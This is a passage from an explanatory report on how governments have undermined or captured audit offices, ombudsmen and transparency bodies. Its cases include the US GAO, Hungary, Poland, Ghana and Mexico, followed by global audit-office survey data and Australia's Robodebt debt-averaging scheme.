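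His answers on impoundment were less convincing. He said he had avoided reading GAO's 12 findings so that he wouldn't prejudge them, and later wrote that he was "not conversant" with the legal questions. But the findings are published decisions of the office he wants to run, and he could have read them without committing himself to anything. He suggested that Congress or the courts should clarify the president's power to withhold money, and the Comptroller General can seek an answer from the courts by suing.

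On 30 November, 540 former GAO employees asked the Senate to restore the bipartisan process. They warned that if one party saw GAO's leadership as partisan, even its strongest evidence would be easy to dismiss. The committee approved Ueland 8–7 along party lines the next day, as FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reports.

The full Senate had not voted on Ueland's nomination as of 1 December. According to Heckman (2026), in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*, Thom Tillis, a Republican, had said he would not support Ueland and was blocking his inclusion in a single vote on many nominees. Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, also Republicans, had raised objections without necessarily committing to vote against him. John Curtis had hesitated but now planned to vote yes.

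The timing of the Senate vote could decide the nomination. Republicans began this Congress with 53 of the 100 seats. If they still have them and every Democrat votes no, three Republican defections would leave a tie that the vice president could break. But Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* notes that Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, takes over a Republican seat in mid-December. After that, three Republican defections would defeat the nomination.

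If the Senate confirms Ueland, the rules that protect an independent Comptroller General will also protect him for his 15-year term. Bobby Kogan, a budget expert at the liberal Center for American Progress, has suggested that Democrats could remove him in 2029 if they hold the presidency and both houses. They would have to allege something like inefficiency or neglect of duty, which the Court in *Bowsher* considered very broad grounds. But removing one Comptroller General for political reasons would make it easier for a later Congress and president to remove the next.

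## Audit offices and ombudsmen in Hungary and Poland

Hungary also gives its chief auditor, the president of the State Audit Office, a 12-year term. Parliament elects him, and the government cannot dismiss him. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party gave the post to one of its own legislators after taking power in 2010, and it chose his successor in 2022. Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) similarly picked its finance minister, Marian Banaś, to run the Supreme Audit Office (NIK) in 2019. He fell out with the party within months and embarrassed it for much of his six-year term.

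### How Fidesz filled the audit office

Hungary's formal rules are close to what INTOSAI recommends. The president of the State Audit Office serves a long, fixed term and must be elected by two-thirds of parliament, which should force the parties to agree on a candidate. Fidesz introduced neither rule. For years, though, the parties could not agree. The office reported that in 2010 it was in its eighth year without vice-presidents, and that it had no elected head from December 2009 until July 2010.

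The deadlock ended because Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 and no longer needed anyone else's votes. It elected László Domokos, one of its members of parliament.

Domokos (2014) wrote in *Megújított közpénzügyek, megújított Állami Számvevőszék* ("Renewed public finances, renewed State Audit Office") that citizens had decided in 2010 that the country must renew itself, and that his office had helped put the economy on a sustainable path. *Culmination of the Powers of the State Audit Office of Hungary* (Domokos, 2016) linked the office's work to the new constitution's rules on balanced budgets and public debt. Domokos described the office as contributing to the government's programme, which is awkward for an auditor who has to judge the results, even if fiscal discipline is a respectable goal.

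When his term ended, parliament elected László Windisch by 136 votes to 23. The opposition party Dialogue objected that nobody had discussed the candidate, according to Hungarian Politics' *New president elected to State Audit Office for 12 year term* (2022). 24.hu's *Megszavazták a legjobban fizető állami tisztségre az új elnököt* (2022) notes that Windisch was a former deputy governor of the central bank and that his term runs until 2034. One party had thus decided in two votes who would run the audit office for 24 years, the length of six ordinary parliaments.

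A long term, like the Comptroller General's 15 years, protects a loyal appointee as much as an independent one, and voters cannot remove him by voting his party out. The two-thirds rule does not solve this, because it forces parties to compromise only when none of them can reach two-thirds alone.

### Penalties without an appeal

The Hungarian audit office can do more than make recommendations. It also audits political parties, and its findings can directly cost them money. A party that accepts a forbidden donation must pay the donation's value to the state and loses the same amount of public funding.

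In spring 2017 Jobbik, then the largest opposition party, ran a billboard campaign that portrayed Orbán as a mafia godfather. The audit office decided that Jobbik had paid too little for the posters and treated the discount, which it valued at about 330 million forints, as an illegal donation, according to Daily News Hungary's *Jobbik to turn to Strasbourg court over state auditor fine*. The total penalty was double that, 663 million forints (about $2.4 million), according to International IDEA's *56. Which institution(s) is responsible for examining financial reports and/or investigating violations?*, which cites the report of international election observers. AP's *Hungary's Jobbik party says fine may keep it out of election* gives 331.7 million, which is probably just the part Jobbik had to pay in.

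The office's argument was reasonable, because Hungarian parties may not take donations from companies, and a company could evade that ban by selling a party posters far below the market price. The billboards belonged to businesses of Lajos Simicska, a tycoon who had broken with Orbán, so a hidden gift was quite plausible.

But the size of the gift depended on the auditors' estimate of a fair price, which no Hungarian court could check because the law governing the office bars courts from reviewing its findings. That rule makes sense for an ordinary audit report, since a ministry should not be able to use a lawsuit to escape criticism, but it makes much less sense when a finding leads automatically to a penalty. Jobbik turned to the European Court of Human Rights, which could not have helped before the election in April 2018. In Poland, the electoral commission reviews party accounts, and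 a party can appeal to the Supreme Court.

The audit office also accused Jobbik of obstructing the audit, but prosecutors found no wilful crime. The office accepted their decision but said it did not affect the audit report, according to Daily News Hungary's *Public prosecutor calls State Audit Office's bluff*.

Jobbik's penalty of 331.7 million forints came four months before the election. *The Hungarian State Audit Office's assault on democracy* (2018), a Hungarian Free Press commentary hostile to the audit office, reports that the party raised 54 million forints from supporters in December. At that rate, it would have needed about six months to pay. The commentary also reports that two other opposition parties, LMP and the Democratic Coalition, refused to pay their penalties. The Democratic Coalition wanted to know which of its offices it had supposedly rented or bought too cheaply, because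 the auditors had not said.

Jobbik still ran in the election and became the second-largest party in parliament. Reuters reported in February 2019 that the party faced another fine, of 273 million forints, over its 2018 campaign spending and had said it might have to disband (Dunai, 2019).

The practice continued under Windisch. In February 2024 he announced that five opposition parties had received more than 261 million forints from abroad for the 2022 election, through a movement founded by their joint candidate for prime minister. The parties had 15 days to pay 520 million forints, split equally among them, and local and European elections were four months away. bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian State Audit Office fines opposition parties for alleged foreign campaign financing* confirms that they had no right of appeal.

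None of this proves that Orbán told the auditors whom to fine, and some of the parties may well have broken the rules. Foreign money in an election is a real concern. But Jobbik's complaint about double standards is serious, because Fidesz could rely on government advertising to spread its messages. An opposition party that needed cheap posters broke the donation rules, while a governing party that let the state pay for its posters did not obviously break any, so an audit office can apply its rules correctly and still mostly hurt one side.

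### The ombudsman's lower rating

Hungary's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, failed by not using powers it had. Ombudsmen and human rights commissions assess one another through the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions. An "A" rating means an institution fully meets the Paris Principles, a set of minimum standards linked to a UN resolution, and gives it the right to speak at the UN Human Rights Council. In March 2022, the Hungarian office's rating fell from A to B after a review by the alliance's accreditation committee.

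According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, the reviewers' reasons were that the commissioner, Ákos Kozma, had not effectively addressed all human rights issues, including those affecting ethnic minorities, LGBTI people, refugees and migrants, and had avoided politically sensitive cases that could have gone to the Constitutional Court. The reviewers saw this as a lack of independence. His inaction mattered more than it would have a decade earlier, because ordinary Hungarians lost the right to challenge a law in the abstract in 2012, while the ombudsman kept it.

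The Helsinki Committee was hardly neutral, since it had sent the reviewers its own critical report. But the European Commission's 2022 rule-of-law report also noted the lower rating and the concerns about independence. It added that the commissioner had gained new powers. These did not make him more independent, and they may have done harm by giving more complaints to someone reluctant to pursue them.

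The Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *Report on the Activities of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary* (2023) opens with a chapter on protecting people's rights during the humanitarian crisis of 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. Kozma's work on this was useful, but it did not require him to confront the government in court. The civil liberties group TASZ (2025) describes the office as one of several human rights institutions that the governing majority had taken over. Kozma's term ended in September 2025.

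### The audit of the central bank's foundation

In March 2025 the audit office published a damaging report on a foundation set up by the central bank and on the investments made with its money. This does not fit a simple account of capture, because György Matolcsy, an old ally of Orbán, had run the bank since 2013. The report led to a criminal investigation into suspected losses of several hundred billion forints, according to Népszava's *Windisch László*, which covers a July 2026 interview with the audit chief.

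Matolcsy denied making a statement the report attributed to him and said the error undermined Windisch's credibility (Telex, *'An inconceivable mistake'*, 2025). Windisch had been Matolcsy's deputy at the bank, so he was not an obvious person to expose the affair.

There are less flattering explanations. Matolcsy's term at the bank ended the same month, so the audit hurt him when he no longer had much power. Windisch told interviewers that the audit had not raised the question of Matolcsy's criminal liability because Matolcsy sat on none of the foundation's boards, though Windisch would not rule it out (mfor.hu's *ÁSZ elnök* summarises the interview). The auditors found no proof of influence "from above", partly because they lacked the powers to look for it.

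Even so, the sums were far larger than anything in the party cases, and the people responsible were on the government's side. The audit probably shows that a party's appointee can still do serious work when the evidence is overwhelming and the person concerned is about to leave office.

### The Polish auditor who fell out with his party

PiS had good reason to expect Banaś to be loyal. He had run the customs service and the tax administration, and was finance minister in Mateusz Morawiecki's government until parliament elected him head of NIK in August 2019. A few weeks later, a television report alleged that men with criminal connections were renting rooms by the hour in a building he owned in Kraków. He denied wrongdoing. PiS leaders asked him to resign, but he refused. His legally protected term, which was meant to keep an ally in office, left them no easy way to remove him once he became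 an opponent.

In May 2021 NIK published its audit of the government's failed attempt to hold the presidential election by post a year earlier, during the pandemic. NIK found that Morawiecki had ordered the post office and the state printing works to prepare the postal vote before parliament had passed a law allowing it, and it referred the matter to prosecutors. Morawiecki replied that the constitution obliged him to hold the election on time and that a postal vote was the safest way to do so. An administrative court had already ruled that his order to the post office was unlawful, and Poland's highest administrative court upheld that ruling in 2024.

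Banaś also deserves some of the credit for disclosing the purchase of Pegasus, an Israeli program that can take over a phone, because he kept attention on it. But NIK made the original finding in 2018, under his predecessor, Krzysztof Kwiatkowski, when it discovered that money for the anti-corruption bureau's spying equipment came from a fund for crime victims, although the law required the state budget to pay for the bureau. Both men testified about this to a Senate committee in January 2022, after researchers had found traces of Pegasus on opposition figures' phones. PiS's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, acknowledged that Poland had the software but denied that the government had used it against the opposition.

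In July 2021, two months after the postal election audit, prosecutor general Zbigniew Ziobro asked parliament to lift Banaś's immunity so that he could face charges over his asset declarations. Ziobro was also justice minister, and NIK was auditing funds under his control, which makes the request look like retaliation. However, the investigation had begun in 2019, well before the audit, and the suspicions were not all political inventions. Prosecutors laid two charges against Banaś in November 2025, under a government that opposed PiS. In June 2026, Rzeczpospolita's *Przełom w sprawie Mariana Banasia. Kolejny krok to akt oskarżenia* reported that they intended to indict him for urging colleagues to disclose confidential tax information.

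His successor also ordered an audit of how Banaś had spent NIK's money. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Majątek za profil na FB i doradca występujący w podwójnej roli* (2026), NIK had paid law firms nearly 270,000 zloty for legal opinions, some of which evidently served Banaś's own needs. One concerned his son, whom he had appointed as an unpaid adviser.

Banaś restored some of NIK's independence more or less by accident. An auditor in a feud with the government has a motive to investigate it thoroughly, and damaging findings also make the government's prosecution of him look vindictive. But he also has a motive to exaggerate, so outsiders need a way to check his findings without relying on his word. The court rulings provided that check for the postal election. It would be unwise to design a system that depends on hostility between the auditor and the prime minister.

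### How Adam Bodnar left office

Poland's ombudsman was harder for PiS to control because the party had not chosen him. The previous parliament had elected Adam Bodnar, a human rights lawyer, to a five-year term in 2015. He criticised the government's changes to the courts and its treatment of minorities. His term ended in September 2020, but by statute he stayed in office until a successor took over, and a successor needed the approval of both houses of parliament. PiS controlled the lower house, but the opposition narrowly controlled the Senate, which rejected PiS's candidates.

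PiS legislators then challenged the statute in the Constitutional Tribunal, where the party's appointees held the majority. On 15 April 2021 the Tribunal ruled that a statute could not indefinitely extend the constitution's five-year term. The rule would lapse after three months, and Bodnar left in July.

The legal argument had some logic, because letting an official stay until a successor is elected gives the politicians who like him a reason to block every successor. Without such a rule, however, his opponents can wait for the post to fall vacant, which would have left citizens with no ombudsman. One of the judges, Stanisław Piotrowicz, had been a prominent PiS legislator until 2019, which made the ruling look like a way to remove a critic.

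PiS could remove Bodnar, but the Senate's veto still prevented it from replacing him with an ally. In July 2021 both houses agreed on Marcin Wiącek, a law professor with support on both sides, whose term ran until July 2026. Hungary's parliament has only one house, so once Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats, it could choose the ombudsman without anyone else's agreement. Bodnar became justice minister in December 2023 in the government that replaced PiS. His critics could cite that as proof that he had always been partisan, but it is weak evidence about his work as ombudsman.

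The appointment of Mariusz Haładyj to lead NIK was more consensual. In September 2025, 421 of the 460 members of the lower house voted for him, and he had served as a deputy minister under both the previous centrist government and PiS. Banaś now says that NIK seems to be a "safety valve for PiS", according to Do Rzeczy's *Banaś uderza w NIK. "Bardzo poważne wątpliwości"*. NIK's early work under Haładyj does not fit that description very well. Gazeta.pl's *Nawrocki nie płacił za pokój IPN. NIK obliczyła wysokość należnych opłat* reports that NIK found a state institute had failed to collect fees for a guest room from Karol Nawrocki, who became president with PiS's support.

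PiS has used NIK's work too. Haładyj said that about 90% of an initial payment of EU recovery money had been used to manage the state's cash flow. A PiS legislator called this an "unbelievable scandal", although Haładyj had said it was not automatically a reason for criticism (wPolityce's *Prezes NIK*).

### Hungary after the 2026 election

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz and won a two-thirds majority. In his victory speech, Magyar told the country's president and seven other senior officials, including Windisch, to resign. He argued that Fidesz had chosen them for political reasons and that he needed to restore checks and balances without waiting for their terms to end, according to Origo's *Reagált az Állami Számvevőszék Magyar Péter felszólítására* (2026). 444's *A miniszterelnök nem mond igazat* (2026) reports that four of the seven, including Windisch, were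 still in office in mid-November.

The new government has removed officials in several ways:

- **Dismissal.** In June Magyar dismissed the head of the Government Control Office, which audits on the government's behalf. The government said the office had properly examined only one suspected corruption case in a year. Fidesz replied that the man's only "crime" was to have investigated Magyar's own time as head of the student loan agency (Infostart's *Nyílt pályázat a Kormányzati Ellenőrzési Hivatal elnöki pozíciójára* (2026)).
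- **An age limit.** A constitutional amendment brought back a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which Fidesz had abolished. It ended the terms of the court's president and three other judges on 1 September, according to Kovács (2026), in *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*.
- **Reorganisation.** In December Tisza legislators introduced a bill to end the term of the competition authority's head on 1 January 2027 and give the authority a three-member board. Orbán had secured him another six years in March, just before the election (Világgazdaság's *Ennyi volt* (2026)).

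Windisch refuses to leave office. In November he told parliament that his office was auditing the 2026 campaign, despite Magyar's claim that it was not, and that the results were due by 12 April 2027. The audit covers whether state events and government programmes amounted to party campaigning, the question that mattered most to the opposition under Orbán. He also said one ministry had ignored his requests for information for half a year, according to Világgazdaság's *Megkérdeztük Windisch Lászlót, mit szól hozzá, hogy Magyar Péter felszólította a távozásra* (2026). If so, the new government is also withholding records from its auditor.

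In early December the quarrel turned to a documentary about Tisza's campaign. The audit office asked the filmmakers for their budget and their correspondence with the party. Magyar objected that the film was privately financed and called Windisch the "soon-to-be former" head of the audit office. The office replied that it had sent similar requests to groups on the Fidesz side, including the organisers of pro-Orbán marches (Portfolio's *Ez is elmúlik* (2026)).

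As in Poland, the dispute is partly personal, because Windisch lives with Magyar's former wife, Judit Varga, a former Fidesz justice minister. He may be fair to Magyar's party, Tisza, but few of its voters will believe that, so he would do better to let a deputy sign its audit.

Magyar has a good argument for removing Windisch early. Windisch's term outlasts this parliament and the next one, and a party that loses an election should not keep control of the offices that check its successor. But removing him early would set the same precedent as removing a Comptroller General for political reasons. *La vendetta del partito Tisza* (2026), from the Fidesz-friendly weekly Mandiner, reports that the political scientist Gábor Török, who often criticised Fidesz's methods, thinks Tisza has crossed a line too. junge Welt's *Magyar-Partei wählt erstmals Verfassungsrichter* (2026) reports that when Tisza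 elected its first constitutional judge two days after presenting him, Amnesty International said Magyar was using "the same procedure as under Orbán".

European law may protect some of these officials better than others. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken the law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early, even though Fidesz had called it part of a reorganisation. EU rules required an independent data protection authority, and they now also protect the heads of competition authorities. No similar rule covers national audit offices, so Windisch's protection comes mostly from a constitution that Tisza has enough votes to amend. *A Vidéki prókátor figyelmeztetett, nem lesz egyszerű eltávolítani az Állami Számvevőszék elnökét* (Mucsi, 2026) reports that the legal commentator Botond Fülöp thinks removing Windisch would be difficult but not impossible.

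If parliament removes Windisch before April, his successor will have to finish the campaign audit. Tisza could elect the successor on its own for a 12-year term, and the new auditor's first big task would be to judge Tisza's finances.

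## The ousting of Ghana's auditor-general and the abolition of Mexico's transparency institute

Fidesz controlled Hungary's watchdogs by choosing who ran them. Ghana's president took office with an auditor-general appointed by a rival, and in 2020 he put the auditor-general on leave for eight months. In 2023, Mexico's government left so many seats empty at its transparency institute that the institute could not issue rulings for five months. The government later abolished the institute.

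### An auditor who could make officials pay

As Ghana's auditor-general, Daniel Domelevo had the constitutional power to disallow unlawful spending and surcharge the officials responsible, which means ordering them to repay the money. Officials can appeal to the High Court, a protection that Hungary's opposition parties did not have. Earlier auditors-general had barely used this power, but in 2017 the Supreme Court ordered the office to start using it.

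President John Mahama had appointed Domelevo in December 2016, after losing an election to Nana Akufo-Addo, so the new government had some reason to distrust him. Domelevo's best-known dispute was with Yaw Osafo-Maafo, the senior minister, over a $1 million deal with the investigations firm Kroll Associates. Domelevo surcharged Osafo-Maafo because he had seen no proof that Kroll did the work. Osafo-Maafo appealed, and the High Court set the surcharge aside. Osafo-Maafo may well have been right about Kroll, but his appeal shows that the government had a lawful way to correct its auditor. When Akufo-Addo then ordered Domelevo to take leave, some people said the government was targeting him over the Kroll deal, according to Yen.com.gh's *Supreme Court Rules On Demolevo's Case*.

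### Leave he had not asked for

According to the Supreme Court of Ghana's *Ghana Center for Democratic Development & 8 Ors vs. Attorney-General* (2023), the president's office told Domelevo on 29 June 2020 to take 123 working days of unused leave from 1 July and hand over to a deputy, Johnson Akuamoah Asiedu. Domelevo went on leave but wrote on 3 July asking the president to reconsider. The president's office replied by adding his leave for 2020, which brought the total to 167 days. INTOSAI and its English-speaking African branch also appealed to Akufo-Addo, without success.

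Nine civil society groups sued in October. The government answered that Ghana's labour law guarantees annual leave and obliges employers to enforce it, and that a president who appoints an official may also discipline him. It also pointed out that President John Atta Mills had sent an earlier auditor-general, Edward Dua Agyeman, on about 264 days' leave in 2009. It argued that the constitution's protection against interference covered Domelevo's audits but did not extend to his leave.

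The argument has some merit, since auditors themselves often recommend compulsory leave because a stand-in may notice fraud that the usual official has been hiding. But that doesn't require eight continuous months of leave, and the president was choosing the stand-in for the person who audited him.

The seven judges rejected the government's case. They held that leave is a right, not a duty, and that public servants generally forfeit leave they don't use, so Domelevo had no accumulated leave to take. Under the constitution, an auditor-general can be removed only in the same way as a senior judge, for misbehaviour, incompetence or infirmity. The judges called the order a "constructive removal" that had bypassed this procedure. They also held that the president may not name an acting auditor-general while the auditor-general is still in office, and that Mills's actions in 2009 could not make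 a later breach lawful.

They found one close parallel, in Malawi. In 2020, after the courts annulled a presidential election, the president ordered the chief justice and another judge to take their accumulated leave until they retired. The High Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

### A ruling that came too late

When Ghana's ruling came on 31 May 2023, Domelevo had been out of office for more than two years. At the end of his leave in March 2021, the Audit Service Board told him that its records gave his date of birth as 1 June 1960, which put him past the retirement age of 60. The board's chairman was Agyeman, whom Mills had sent on leave. Domelevo said he was born in 1961 and had corrected an old record long before. The president's office told him to retire.

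The Supreme Court wrote that Domelevo had turned 60 during his leave, which fits neither the board's date nor his own. He turned 60 a month before the leave began if the board was right, or about three months after it ended if he was. By Domelevo's date, the government kept him out of the job for roughly his last 11 months.

The case took 31 months from the writ to the judgment. The Attorney-General had 14 days to respond and took eight months, by which time the leave was over. The judges remarked that the plaintiffs "went to sleep" instead of forcing him to respond. The two sides then spent a year agreeing on a list of issues, a step for which the court's rules set no deadline. The court took almost 11 more months to assemble a proper panel, which then decided the case in two weeks.

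The judges declared that the leave order, the acting appointment and the stand-in's performance of the auditor-general's functions were void, but gave no instructions about the audits the stand-in had carried out in those months. They dismissed the requests for injunctions as moot because Domelevo had retired and Ghana had a new auditor-general. The court did not award Domelevo compensation, though Ransford Gyampo, a political scientist, said he should receive it, according to Osei (2023), in *Gyampo hails ruling on Domelevo’s forced leave; says he should be compensated*.

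The ruling still establishes that future presidents can't use leave to get rid of an auditor, and the judges decided the case even though it was moot because they thought it could happen again. But a president who only wants to stop a particular auditor can accept losing in court three years later. In the American inspectors general case, the judge also reinstated nobody after finding that the president had broken the law. For a watchdog close to retirement or the end of a term, the most useful remedy is a temporary order in the first weeks that keeps her at work while the case continues. Without such an order, the law could add the lost months to her term.

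### What Mexico's INAI could order

Mexico's National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI) decided what auditors, journalists and citizens could see, though it was not itself an audit office. A constitutional reform in 2014 made it independent of the government. According to Mexico's federal audit office, the ASF, it covered federal authorities, political parties, unions, public trusts and private bodies that spent public money.

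If a ministry refused to release a contract, the person who had asked for it could appeal to INAI within 15 days, without a lawyer, and INAI could order the ministry to hand it over. Only the president's legal adviser could challenge a ruling, and only on grounds of national security. Few of the watchdogs in the earlier cases had such direct power over the government.

INAI had seven commissioners and needed five to decide a case. The Senate elected them, but the president could object to its choices. In March 2023 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador vetoed two new commissioners, and another commissioner's term expired at the end of that month, leaving only four. The Senate did not fill the seats. As with the American boards that lost their quorum, INAI could no longer decide cases even though the law had not changed.

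INAI could not rule for 151 days, and 5,994 appeals piled up. Olivera reported for the news agency NotiPress in 2024 that it later decided about 420 cases a week. At that rate, the backlog amounted to about 14 weeks of work. Agencies that had refused to release records could keep withholding them in the meantime. In August 2023 Mexico's Supreme Court temporarily allowed the four remaining commissioners to decide cases. That order took five months, which is slow, but it came before the institute was abolished.

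### From an institute to a ministry

The constitutional reform that abolished INAI took effect in December 2024, and a new transparency law followed on 20 March 2025. *El nuevo modelo de acceso a la información pública en México* (Salvatierra and Guevara, 2026), a guide from the think tank Fundar, describes the new system. Appeals against the federal government now go to Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), a unit of the anti-corruption ministry. In the other branches of government, internal control offices hear appeals against their own institutions. Agencies must still obey the rulings, but the people who make them now work for the government or the institution that refused the request.

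Someone who loses an appeal can go to court. The new law provides for specialised transparency courts, but court cases are slower, and most people will need a lawyer. The law also makes some improvements, including a longer list of information that agencies must publish without being asked.

It also gives agencies more grounds for withholding information. *El rediseño y la judicialización del derecho de acceso a la información* (2026), by the Mexican office of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, counts 17, up from 13. Agencies can now cite harm to "social peace" or to the "interest of the State", terms that Mexican law does not define. Another new ground covers anything that endangers the operation or integrity of technological systems that the federal government develops, buys or runs. A ministry that used software to score benefit claims could cite this ground to withhold the software's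 documentation, though it would still have to show that disclosure would cause real harm.

The law also says that agencies need not create new documents to answer a request. Salvatierra and Guevara expect agencies to use this provision to refuse requests for tables or open data. Such refusals would make it harder to check government use of AI, because showing that a system treats one group worse than another usually requires a table of results, which the agency may never have made.

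ARTICLE 19 seems mistaken in one of its complaints, that agencies need not publish their lists of secret files. The provision of the law that it quotes requires each agency to publish such a list every six months.

### The government's case and the missing comparison

López Obrador and his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, argued that INAI was expensive, duplicated work the government could do itself, and served elites instead of ordinary people. *Presidential Narrative and Dismantling of the INAI* (Chavelas González and Tovar Mendoza, 2026) examines how presidents talked about the institute from 2018 to 2025 and treats its abolition as part of a wider erosion of democracy.

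The cost argument is weak. INAI spent 1,033 million pesos in 2024, according to the finance ministry, or about eight pesos (40 US cents) per Mexican. The government saves less than that, since it still has to pay someone to hear appeals. The duplication argument is hard to reconcile with the new system, which replaced 33 institutes, one federal and 32 in the states, with more than 270 authorities. The complaint about elites is stronger, because party leaders in the Senate bargained over who became a commissioner. But moving the work into a ministry gives the governing party even more control over it.

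It is too early to tell how much INAI's abolition has reduced Mexicans' access to information. INAI received 17,909 appeals between 1 January and 23 October 2024, Olivera reports, 6.3% more than in the same period of 2023. The electoral institute (INE), which now hears appeals against itself, had received 84 about access to information by 18 December 2025, according to its *Estadísticas de procedimientos* (2025). The two totals are not comparable, because INAI covered the whole federal level and its figure includes appeals about personal data. The new law also suspended appeals for a time, which is one of the points ARTICLE 19 has challenged in court. A fall in appeals could mean that agencies refuse fewer requests or that people have given up. The share of appeals that requesters win would be more informative.

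### Audit offices worldwide

The best global figures on audit offices come from the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports these offices and surveys them every three years. In the latest published survey, from 2023, 166 offices responded, according to IDI's *What is the Global SAI Stocktaking Report?*. IDI uses some of the answers to calculate an independence score based on the eight principles of the Mexico Declaration. The average score was 73 out of 100, one point lower than in 2020 among offices that answered both times. This was the third survey in a row to find a decline.

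IDI's *Institutional Capacities* (2023) gives the details:

| Measure | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Offices with full access to information | 44% | 46% |
| Offices reporting government interference in their budget | 44% | 44% |
| Offices that can appeal to a supreme court or similar against interference | 39% | 43% |
| Average share of audit reports published | 77% | 69% |

The score for access fell by three points because many offices that used to get most of what they needed now get little, even though the first row looks like a small improvement. In 2017, 70% reported full access.

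These are the offices' own answers, which is a serious limitation. A captured auditor has little reason to report interference, and one who wants foreign support may exaggerate it. A one-point fall is also too small to mean much by itself, but the drop in access since 2017 is much harder to dismiss.

Offices can also score well on the survey for good laws that governments may ignore. Legal protection for the head of the office is the highest-scoring indicator, and 80% of offices say they have it. Ghana's constitution gave Domelevo that protection, and the Supreme Court heard the case about him, but he still lost his post. OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions*, a 2026 report written with IDI, therefore also covers unwritten habits. When 50 audit offices named what undermined their independence, 43% of the answers concerned informal pressures, not the law.

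### Help for threatened auditors

IDI also runs a rapid advocacy mechanism for audit offices under threat, to which anyone can submit a report. IDI checks the report against the Mexico Declaration, works out a response with the office and then follows up. The response may be a public statement, a visit to the country or help drafting a better law. IDI cannot order a government to do anything, so it relies on embarrassment and the influence of aid donors.

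Only the head of the audit office can formally ask IDI to open a case. This stops outsiders from involving an office in a dispute it does not want, but it works badly when the government has just replaced the head with someone more obedient. IDI can still make public statements. A month after Domelevo's leave began, IDI (2020) published a statement of concern that urged all parties to follow the law, but he stayed on leave.

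Audit offices had reported 48 threats through the mechanism by the end of 2025, according to IDI (2026). The OECD counts 18 cases opened since 2018, which led to four reports and seven statements of concern. In 2025 IDI received eight reports and opened cases in Bulgaria, Costa Rica, Kosovo and Montenegro. IDI has cited the growing number of cases as a sign that interference is rising, but the number would grow anyway as more auditors heard about the new complaints service.

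IDI's own staff judged that 21 of its responses fully or mostly addressed the threat, two more than its target. The figure counts responses, not offices rescued, and there have been only 18 cases. Marian Banaś and Gene Dodaro both praise the mechanism on IDI's website, which suggests that auditors like having it but doesn't show that governments back down. IDI postponed an evaluation from 2025 to 2026.

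In September 2025, police in The Gambia entered the office of Auditor General Momodou Ceesay and removed him by force after he turned down a seat in the cabinet. In *Statement from the INTOSAI Donor Cooperation Goodwill Ambassador on SAI Independence* (Clark, 2025), Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, called this shocking and pointed out that Gambian law requires several steps before a removal, including an independent tribunal. The dispute was already on its way to the courts when she published her statement.

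## Robodebt and the Australian ombudsman

In early 2017, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt, an automated system for collecting welfare debts, while it was running. He criticised its letters, website and telephone service but did not say that the debts lacked a legal basis, and the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. The government did not need to force him out, as Ghana's did its auditor, or abolish his office, as Mexico's did its transparency institute.

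The system's official name was the Online Compliance Intervention, but Australians know it as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services ran it. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and employed the experts on social security law.

### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases many welfare payments on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office has employers' totals for the year. Robodebt spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights, or over the employment period the employer had listed, and compared the result with what the recipient had declared. If the averaged income was higher, the department asked the recipient to explain. If she did not answer, or confirmed only that the yearly total was right, the system treated the average as her real income and calculated a debt.

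Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and draws benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 each fortnight. It bills her 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing. A 10% recovery fee, which the system could add automatically, would bring the bill to A$6,435.

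The ombudsman's report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn 2017), describes the very similar case of "Ms H". She had left a job in November 2010 before claiming benefits, but the tax data showed her working there all year. The department billed her A$5,874.53 and later reduced the debt to zero.

Averaging could also favour some recipients, though this did not compensate the people the system overcharged. Under the same simplified rule, someone on benefits all year who earned A$200 every second fortnight should lose A$50 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$650 in total. Averaging would give an income of A$100 in every fortnight, and so no debt.

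The department used to find about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigate roughly 20,000 of the riskiest, and it could get pay records from employers. For 2016–17 it planned about 783,000 interventions. This was possible partly because it stopped asking employers and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had held six years earlier. Much of the saving therefore came from dropping the check that made the calculation reliable. Staff had used averaging before, but seldom, and usually when the recipient agreed or other evidence showed a steady income.

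### What the departments knew

In 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Early the next year, the department told Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law. According to a government summary of the later public inquiry, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Human Services then removed the references to averaging from its proposal, and the version that went to cabinet ministers said there would be no change in how the department assessed income.

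Human Services also had evidence that the method did not work. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand.

### What the ombudsman asked for and what he got

The ombudsman's office received 331 complaints about Robodebt debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to the Parliament of Australia. Richard Glenn, the acting ombudsman, opened an investigation on his own initiative on 10 January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) confirms that his office used its statutory powers to request documents, including legal advice.

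The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later reconstructed the exchange with Social Services:

- **16 January.** Officials met the ombudsman's staff. They knew that the investigation covered compliance with the law, but did not mention the 2014 advice.
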